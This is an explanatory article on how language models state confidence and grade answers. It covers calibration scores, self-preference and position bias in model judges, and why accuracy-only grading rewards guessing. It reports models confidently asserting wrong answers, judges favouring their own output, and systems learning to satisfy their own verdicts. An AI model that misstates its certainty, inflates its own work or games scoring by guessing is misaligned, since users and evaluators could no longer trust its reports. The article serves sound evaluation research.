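# Overconfident wrong answers and self-preference in language models, and how they are measured

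## How a language model expresses confidence and how it judges answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often express high confidence in their wrong answers. Researchers call a model overconfident when its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. Developers also use these models to grade answers, sometimes including the grading model's own. Many models show self-preference when they do this, meaning that they favour their own output more than its quality warrants.

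Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. It answers Sydney and puts its confidence at 95%. The user then shows it both its own answer and another model's answer, Canberra, and asks which is better, and it picks Sydney.

Neither step proves a general fault, because overconfidence and self-preference are patterns over many answers. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence wrong, and the Sydney answer could be one of these. Similarly, a judge that makes occasional errors will sometimes err in its own favour. The evidence for either fault therefore has to come from large sets of questions.

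### From next words to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3, while thousands of other tokens share the rest. The program can always pick the most likely token, or it can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers on different runs.

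A base model is trained to predict the next token over a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it, first on example conversations and then by rewarding the replies that raters like best. Post-training improves the model's answers but makes its probabilities a worse guide to accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and widened the gap between confidence and accuracy (the expected calibration error) by 13.1 points. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly)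 Know What They Know*, had seen calibration worsen in a similar way at the AI company Anthropic. They did not find this surprising, since rewards tend to push a model's probabilities towards whatever earns the most reward.

A post-trained model receives a conversation as a single text, in which special markers separate the turns and label each one as the user's or the assistant's. These labels are typically the model's only explicit sign of whether it wrote a passage or someone else supplied it, as Kadavath and colleagues point out. An experimenter can put an answer such as "Sydney" in either turn, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this choice alone changes how confident a model is in the answer.

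### Ways of obtaining a confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) calculates this by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If "Sydney" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.99, the answer scores 0.59. Long answers get low scores this way merely because they are long, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.77 in this example.

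The probability a model gives an answer depends on how the answer is worded and on the text before it. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to produce a letter. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

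A second method asks the model to check its work. Kadavath and colleagues show it the question and its answer, labelled "Proposed Answer", and offer two options, (A) True and (B) False. The model's confidence, called P(True), is the probability it assigns to (A). Wording matters less here because the model gives its judgment of "Sydney" as a single letter. Like answer probability, though, P(True) requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide.

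Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a prompt that contains the question, the model's full response and a request for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). The 95% for Sydney is a stated confidence of this type. Some studies use verbal grades instead. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered seven, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to equally spaced numbers, so that "somewhat high" counts as 0.67. Stated confidence can be collected through any chat window, but the model generates the "95" as text, and it need not match the probability the model gave to "Sydney" when it answered.

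The last common method measures confidence by how often the model repeats an answer, rather than by what it writes about itself. The experimenter asks the same question many times with random sampling turned on, then uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sets out this formula. If the model answers "Sydney" in seven of ten runs, and no other answer is more common, its confidence is 0.7. Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one, and a mistake that the model makes on every run gets the maximum score of 1.

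So one wrong answer can get a confidence of 0.59, 0.7, 0.77 or 0.95, depending on the method. Those figures are invented, but real methods also differ, both in the level of confidence they give and in what it predicts. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later he showed them their answers and let them choose between passing the answer on to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models that answer without a reasoning stage, stated confidence predicted that choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability predicted correctness better, ranking a right answer above a wrong one in 62% to 80% of pairs, depending on model and dataset, against 53% to 65% for a verbal grade, where chance is 50%. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly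 reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models whose stated confidence was informative still mostly failed to use it sensibly when deciding whether to answer. Confidence can nevertheless indicate which answers a model is most likely to withhold, even if the model withholds far too few of them.

### Models as judges

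A model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and argued for it because chatbots handle open-ended requests that have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive. In their data, the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. Raw agreement overstates how well a judge matches humans, however, because two raters will agree on some items by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) corrected for this across 21 judges. On the same set of questions, 85% agreement corresponded to roughly 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

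Benchmarks and leaderboards nevertheless use judges to rank models. In the original Arena-Hard test, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes it, GPT-4 compared each model's replies to 500 difficult prompts with replies from a different version of GPT-4, so the judge and the baseline belonged to the same model family. Judges also supply training signals. In *Rubricon* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded a smaller model's attempts during training and then graded the finished model in the test. If a judge favours a certain kind of answer, this training can pass the preference on. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) worry in particular about systems that train on their own verdicts, since they may learn to satisfy their own preferences without getting better at the task.

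Two of the three judging formats are pairwise comparison and direct scoring. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the question with both answers, Sydney and Canberra, and names the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairings grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Direct scoring avoids this because the judge scores each answer alone, for example giving "Sydney" nine out of ten. Zheng and colleagues caution that single scores can miss fine differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

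The third format is a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge ticks or leaves blank. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the usual scoring method, which is to divide the total weight of the criteria the answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria. If a rubric for a question about Australia's capital gives "names the correct capital" a weight of 5 and "answers in one sentence" a weight of 1, a one-sentence answer naming Sydney should score 1/6, or 0.17. A judge that mistakes Sydney for the capital ticks both criteria and gives the answer a 1. Real rubrics are longer. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 cases, or about ten per case.

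The format also affects how much self-preference a study finds. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a comparison of judges on medical answers, Qwen 3.5 122B inflated the scores of its own answers the second most of any judge. It still ranked them above only 30.2% of competing answers, because they were too weak for the inflation to raise their rank much. The GPT model Terra had the most negative bias of any judge when scoring its own answers, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

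### Position bias, and why pairs appear in both orders

In a pairwise comparison, a judge can favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, regardless of who wrote it. This is called position bias. Zheng and colleagues measured it in 2023 by generating two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and showing each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. When the verdict changed with the order, the judges usually favoured whichever answer came first.

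An experimenter who always put the judge's own answer first would therefore mistake position bias for self-preference. The standard precaution is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A judge that automatically picks the first answer then votes once for Sydney and once for Canberra, and the votes cancel. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when an answer wins in both orders, and treat a split as a tie. Pombal and colleagues also count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. Asking twice in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, almost always repeated their own verdicts, yet their shares of votes for the first position were 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points away from an even split.

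Newer judges show much less position bias, at least on ordinary pairs. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than simply repeating the comparison did, compared with 37 and 21 more for two older judges. They also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option and write no text. All eight had the bias.

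Judges have more trouble with closely matched answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) made four judges choose between similar summaries of the same news article, nearly equal in length. Reversing the order flipped between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, and the judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. These judges were older than the best ones in the other study, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers think position decides the verdict when little else separates the answers. If so, order should be a fairly small risk when a judge compares Sydney with Canberra, and a larger one when it compares two competent essays. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that position also affects rubric scoring, as judges picking a score from a list preferred options at particular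 places in it.

### One answer, two measurements

The 95% and the vote for Sydney are both the model's assessments of an answer it produced. The percentage is how likely the model thinks the answer is to be correct, and the vote is the result of comparing it with another answer. If a model's confidences behaved like proper probabilities, the vote would follow from the percentage. With 95% on Sydney, at most 5% is left for Canberra, so a judge that picks the more likely answer must pick Sydney, whoever wrote it. The vote would then reflect the model's error about Australia and would not show whether it favors its own answers.

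Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models about each of the four options of a question in turn. Only one option can be right, but the models' confidences added up to more than 100% on average with every method the researchers used. For example, a model might give 95% confidence that Sydney is the capital of Australia and, when asked separately, 90% that Canberra is. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) documents a related mismatch called the generator-validator gap. The scores a model assigns to candidate answers when it produces them are often inconsistent with the scores it assigns when it checks them.

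A model's stated confidence in an answer therefore doesn't determine whether it will choose that answer over another. A model may say it is 95% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then vote for Canberra when shown that option, so it makes a confident error without voting for its own answer. It may also put only 40% on Sydney and still choose it, which would be consistent if it put 30% on Canberra.

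A judge's vote for its own wrong answer is also weaker evidence of self-preference than it seems, because the judge may be lenient towards every model or may not know the correct answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. Stated confidence is also hard to interpret. On questions that a model had got wrong, Kim and Kang found its confidence in its own wrong answer 0.044 higher than in another model's wrong answer, although the prompt did not reveal who had written either. They note the resemblance to self-preference, but suggest that the model may simply be agreeing with what it already takes to be true.

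Whether overconfidence and self-preference have the same cause or separate causes is an empirical question. A shared cause could be missing knowledge, or a tendency, acquired in post-training, to defend whatever appears in the assistant's turn. The Australian example cannot settle the question, because Sydney is both the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability and the answer it wrote. An experiment has to vary one of these while holding the other fixed.

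## Tests that ask a model how sure it is

To test stated confidence, researchers typically ask a model hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers and have it state its confidence in each answer. They then grade the answers and compare the stated confidence with the grades. Researchers use several scores for this comparison, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Scores for confidence

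Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives a confidence of 90% for five of its answers, three of which are right, and 60% for the other five, two of which are right. Its mean confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 50%, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

A reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels a model is overconfident. Researchers group answers of similar confidence and plot one point per group, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A model with one point at 90% confidence and 60% accuracy and another at 60% confidence and 40% accuracy is overconfident at both levels, because both points are below the diagonal.

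The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

The two gaps are 0.30 and 0.20 and the groups are equally large, so the ECE is 0.25. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so overconfidence in one group cannot cancel underconfidence in another. The ECE is therefore never smaller than the overall difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

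The Brier score needs no groups. It compares each confidence with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The ten answers add up to 3.05, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.305. A perfect score is 0.

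Some researchers measure only a model's mean confidence on its wrong answers. The model here put 90% on two wrong answers and 60% on the other three, so its mean is 72%. This is the most direct measure of confident error, but it means little without the model's accuracy. A calibrated model that puts 90% on every answer is also 90% confident in its mistakes, but only about 10% of its answers are wrong.

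The last common score, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer received more confidence in nine of them, the wrong answer in four, and the two tied in twelve. The AUROC is therefore (9 + 6) ÷ 25, or 0.60, compared with 0.50 for chance.

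Now take a second model that says 50% every time and is right half the time.

| Score | The ten answers | Always 50%, half right |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 25 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.305 | 0.25 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 72% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A user with time to check five of the first model's ten answers would do best to check the 60% group, which contains three of the five errors. With the second model, the user has to pick five answers at random and will find two and a half errors on average.

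Calibration also does not measure how often a model is wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly but has zero calibration error because it assigns 0% confidence to each answer. A model that assigns 0% confidence to every answer and is always right has the largest possible calibration error.

Another weakness of the ECE is that it depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Suppose all five of the 60% answers had been right. That group would be 40 points underconfident and the other 30 points overconfident, for an ECE of 0.35. A researcher who put all ten answers into one group would compare 75% average confidence with 80% accuracy and report an ECE of 0.05. Groups that are too small make the ECE too high. With one answer per group, a right answer at about 80% confidence counts as a gap of 0.2 and a wrong one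 as a gap of 0.8, so even a calibrated model with confidences near 80% would get an ECE of about 0.32. Most researchers use ten equal ranges of confidence and at least a few hundred answers.

### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, meaning that they published their plan of analysis in advance. The models put 88% on their preferred answers on average and were right 79% of the time. (The results for the separate question sets imply lower levels, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the same gap of nine points.)

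The results behind that average differ widely between the sets. The figures here are means over the eleven models, calculated from the individual results Michael and colleagues published.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science, multiple choice | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True or false | 82% | 92% | +10 |
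| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Rating answers supplied with the question | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Overconfidence shrinks as questions get easier and eventually turns into underconfidence. The nine-point average therefore depends partly on which questions were chosen. BoolQ and HaluEval supplied more than two thirds of the questions, and the average overconfidence on the other 2,005 is very close to zero.

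Difficulty also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 70B got 38% of the logic puzzles right with a mean confidence of 90%, so it was overconfident by 51 points. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), got 97% of the same puzzles right with a mean confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident by 15 points.

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to isolate it. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to guess the age at which they will die. The model also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, a model might guess 78 for a 25-year-old American man and state a 35% chance of being within five years. US government life tables give the true probability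 for any such guess, so the researchers can compare the 35% with an exact figure instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome. A narrower margin makes the question harder and leaves everything else the same.

The models guessed the ages well. Ten of the eleven had success rates of 53% to 55%, close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would have averaged. But they misjudged how likely their guesses were to be right. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% confidence in guesses that had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% confidence in guesses that had a 92.0% chance. Their confidence rose by only 46 points between the two conditions, while the true chance rose by 82.

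Michael and colleagues also calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. A model scores about 0 if its confidence follows difficulty exactly and about 1 if its confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 0.996, so it was about as confident of hitting a one-year window as a 20-year one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The five models classed as reasoning models averaged 0.168, and the other six averaged 0.732.

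Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check every response for signs of this. It found strong evidence in more than 70% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Only 35 to 45 responses from each of these three models showed no sign of the tables, too few to conclude much. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because 692 of its responses showed no sign of the tables. Its ECE on those responses was still only 0.037. The hard-easy effect also persisted in the responses without such signs.

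The cause of the effect is less certain than its existence. The simplest explanation, which Michael and colleagues favour for much of it, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Such a signal varies less than the thing it measures, so confidence is too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. On this account, a model can look overconfident on a hard test without having a general bias towards confidence. Overconfidence with the one-year margin is still a real failure, because the question contains enough information to infer that a one-year target is hard to hit.

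### Low accuracy and high overconfidence

If confidence changes little from question to question, the least accurate model will have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. This makes it hard to interpret much-discussed results in which weak models appear to be the most overconfident. Ghosh and Panday (2026) reported one such result in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, named after the psychologists who reported that people with little skill tend to overestimate it. They asked each of four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, 24,000 trials in all, and requested an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 each time.

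| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 | 0.726 |

Kimi K2's ECE of 0.726 is extreme, and it reached 0.940 on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions. The model was less confident than either Gemini model, but its accuracy was unusually low. Some of its accuracy scores are hard to believe. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose among four endings to a passage, it scored 6.6%, while random guessing would score 25%. A model that merely lacked knowledge would not do so badly, so an error in how its answers were read or marked is more likely.

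Some of the confidences Ghosh and Panday recorded must also have been outside the 0-to-100 scale. They report a mean of 99.5 and a standard deviation of 16.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with that mean the standard deviation can be at most about 7. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the maximum is about 35 and they report 41.0, which they interpret as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question. The claimed link between low accuracy and overconfidence is also much less clear without Kimi K2, since the most accurate of the three remaining models is not the best calibrated.

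These doubts matter less for the comparison between benchmarks. All three other models were far more overconfident on TriviaQA, where they got 46% to 60% of questions right, than on ARC's science questions, where they got at least 88% right. Their ECEs were 0.40 to 0.43 on TriviaQA and 0.03 to 0.11 on ARC. This resembles the hard-easy effect, though strict marking of free-text answers could account for part of the difference.

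*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* shows how much accuracy alone can change ECE and Brier scores. If a model gives every answer the same confidence q, and q is higher than its accuracy a, its ECE is q − a. Its Brier score is a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q², which equals (q − a)² + a(1 − a). When q is 0.95 for both models, one that gets 80% right has an ECE of 0.15 and a Brier score of 0.18, while one that gets 25% right has an ECE of 0.70 and a Brier score of 0.68.

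The same paper uses three controls to make the comparison fairer. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which makes their accuracy equal. Another keeps all the questions but gives the stronger model's right answers less weight and its wrong answers more, until its weighted accuracy matches the weaker model's. The third has both models rate the same candidate answers. Across 120 comparisons of open-weight models, the model with the lower ECE kept its lead under all three controls in only 28.3% of cases. With stated confidence, matching accuracy by weighting reversed the ranking of large and small models in 53% of comparisons. The common finding that larger models are better calibrated may therefore, in many cases, mean only that larger models know more.

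### Changing the question or the request

Researchers can also change a model's accuracy by changing the test instead of the model. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, did this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that are hard for many models. He asked six models each question twice, once on its own and once with four answer options. One option was correct, and GPT-4o-mini had written the other three to be plausible but wrong.

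When the models were shown alternative answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.450 to 0.037. For Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, accuracy rose from 5% to 44% and ECE fell from 0.810 to 0.361. Most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy, since confidence changed little. When a model is overconfident in every group, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, GPT-4o's confidence went from about 80% to at most 77%, and Llama's from about 86% to 80%. GPT-4-turbo's stayed at about 82%, while its accuracy rose by 45 points.

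The options always included the right answer, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model sees only wrong ones. Chhikara does report how often the options led a model away from a right answer, and concludes that larger models are more prone to distraction. That conclusion depends on dividing these cases by all the answers that the options changed, for better or worse, which gives 8% for GPT-4o and 4% to 6% for the three smallest models. But GPT-4o had many more right answers to lose. As a share of the questions each model first answered correctly, the figures are about 9% for GPT-4o and 28% to 30% for the three smallest, which suggests that smaller models are more prone to distraction.

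The wording of the request for confidence also matters. Michael and colleagues asked for "the probability that your answer is correct". Ghosh and Panday asked for a number between 0, "completely uncertain", and 100, "absolutely certain". The second scale is not a probability scale. A model that guesses at random among four options is completely uncertain, so it should output 0 on this scale, but it has a 25% chance of being right. The ECE formula treats numbers from both scales as probabilities.

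For the multiple-choice sets, Michael and colleagues asked models to give every option a probability, with a total of 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidences add up to more than 100% when the total isn't fixed, so this rule probably lowers the figure for the chosen answer. The two sets with underconfidence, SciQ and SAT-EN, used this format. On BoolQ, where the models were overconfident despite fairly high accuracy, they gave a single number. Format may therefore explain some of the difference between these sets, but it cannot explain all of the underconfidence, because the models also gave a single number on LifeEval and were still too cautious with the 20-year margin.

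In the HaluEval test, the models rated their confidence in answers supplied with the questions. About half of these answers were deliberately false, and the prompt described each as the model's own earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, compared with 60% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. On questions they answered themselves, the two models were mostly within ten points of each other. A model's overconfidence on one kind of request therefore poorly predicts its overconfidence on another.

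Models also state their confidence in coarse steps. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the confidence figures from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from reasoning models. Token probabilities are not rounded this way, but for the three models that supplied them, Michael and colleagues found that they were generally higher than the stated confidences and slightly worse calibrated. They caution that a model that has already written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning will then give C a very high probability, however uncertain it was. None of these requests set a penalty for confident mistakes.

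### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from more than a hundred subjects, is the best-known benchmark that reports calibration alongside accuracy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025. Models answer each question and give a confidence from 0% to 100% (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A separate model, o3-mini, checks the answers against the key.

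The published score is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, given as a percentage, rather than an ECE. It squares the gap in each group before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. In the ten-answer example, it would be √((0.30² + 0.20²) ÷ 2), or about 0.255, compared with an ECE of 0.25.

In the first results, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 89. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, answered 8.0% correctly, with an error of 83. Phan and colleagues took this as a sign that the models confidently make up answers when a question is too hard for them.

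The organisers' method of choosing questions guarantees some of that error. They tried each submission on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this filter and went to human reviewers. If a perfectly calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 1,000 answers, it gets 800 right, and the filter removes those questions. Its confidence is still 80% on the remaining 200, but all of those answers are wrong. The effect is strongest for the models used as the filter, and weaker for later models to the extent that they make different mistakes.

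Later models have much higher accuracy and lower calibration error. On Scale Labs' December 2026 leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top model has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39. For comparison, a model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have an error of roughly 100 minus its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
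|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Third place, December 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

The third-place model has an error of 51, compared with GPT-4o's 89. But its error would have been only about 54 if it had reported full confidence in every answer, so nearly all of its improvement over GPT-4o comes from answering more questions correctly. The second-place model has almost the same accuracy but an error of 20, which puts its mean confidence at about 67% or lower. Both models took the same test, so neither accuracy nor the choice of questions explains the difference. This is good evidence that a leading model can be much less overconfident than its rivals on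 very hard questions. Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration, since the most accurate model on the leaderboard has nearly twice the error of the second-place model. Scale Labs lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is in fourth place with 46.1% accuracy.

Mistakes in the answer key also inflate these errors, because a confident right answer that the key marks wrong looks like overconfidence. According to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's organisers partly replicated the finding. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected questions and answers and tested the models again to measure the effect on scores. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56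 to 49. On the revised questions alone, its accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 45. The error is still large after the corrections, so faulty keys account for only a minor part of this model's overconfidence on the benchmark.

### Longer reasoning and confidence in wrong answers

Reasoning models did better than others in LifeEval, and Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that training on reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning-heavy tasks. Part of that advantage may again come from higher accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* compared the same models with and without a reasoning stage, and found that matching their accuracy by weighting reversed the calibration ranking in up to 60% of the comparisons that used stated confidence.

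Reasoning could also make calibration worse, because everything a model has written influences what it writes next. If it settles on a wrong answer early, the following steps may mostly support that answer. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this "hypothesis lock-in". They predict that a little reasoning improves calibration but that more of it eventually makes calibration worse.

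Researchers wrote 47 trick questions and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B with four different instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. They then asked the model for its confidence, from 0 to 1. One question was whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. The model wrongly answered yes with a confidence of 1.0, both when it answered directly and when it reasoned briefly first.

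| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 49 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 98% | 25 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 99% | 34 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 74% | 98% | 25 points | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath base their main claim on the last column, where calibration is worst after light reasoning. Those values cannot be right, because the ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. With 49 points of overconfidence, it must be at least 0.49, but the reported value is 0.044. The ECE values in all four rows are too low. The overconfidence column shows nearly the opposite pattern, with the largest gap under no reasoning and a gap about half as large under heavy reasoning. Confidence rose by only about three points, but it had little room to go higher.

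Even that comparison is weak, because only 42% of the responses across the whole study contained an answer and a confidence that the researchers could use. They discarded replies such as "moderately confident". If a model hedges when it is unsure, discarding those replies raises its average confidence. The researchers also tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B only without reasoning, so the study can't show whether the pattern changes with size.

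*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) uses a better design for this question. It selects the questions that a model got wrong at every depth of reasoning and measures how the expected calibration error (ECE) changes with depth. Accuracy on these questions is always zero, so the ECE is the model's mean confidence in its wrong answers. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This fits the idea that a longer argument for a wrong answer makes a model more confident in it.

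By design, these are only the questions on which reasoning never helped. On many others, longer reasoning corrects a wrong answer, as it did for Llama on more than a quarter of the trick questions, if its usable responses are representative. A user who turns up the reasoning setting can therefore expect fewer wrong answers, but the model may be slightly more confident in those that remain.

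## Scoring rules that reward guessing, and tests that penalise it

A model that doubts its answer can decline to give one, for example by replying "I don't know", instead of stating a low confidence. Most tests give no marks for this, so a model that guesses when it is unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable one that declines. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors posted in September 2025, attributes the persistence of hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) to this way of marking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

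The argument combines a mathematical proof that base models will make certain errors with an analysis of test scores that suggests why post-training does not remove them.

### Producing valid answers and recognising them

The proof divides all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and assumes that the training data contain no errors. If a model trained on such data still produces errors, false statements in the data cannot be the only cause.

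The next step is a sorting task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training data, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. Texts with a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors) count as "valid" and all others as "error". The proof then links the model's mistakes in sorting to its mistakes in writing:

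share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of sorting mistakes − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ (delta) measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model produces texts above the threshold with how often those texts occur in the training data.

A person's birthday, for example, has one valid date and 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it sorts every date as an error. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the share of sorting mistakes is 50%. Since δ is 0, the formula gives a share of errors of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

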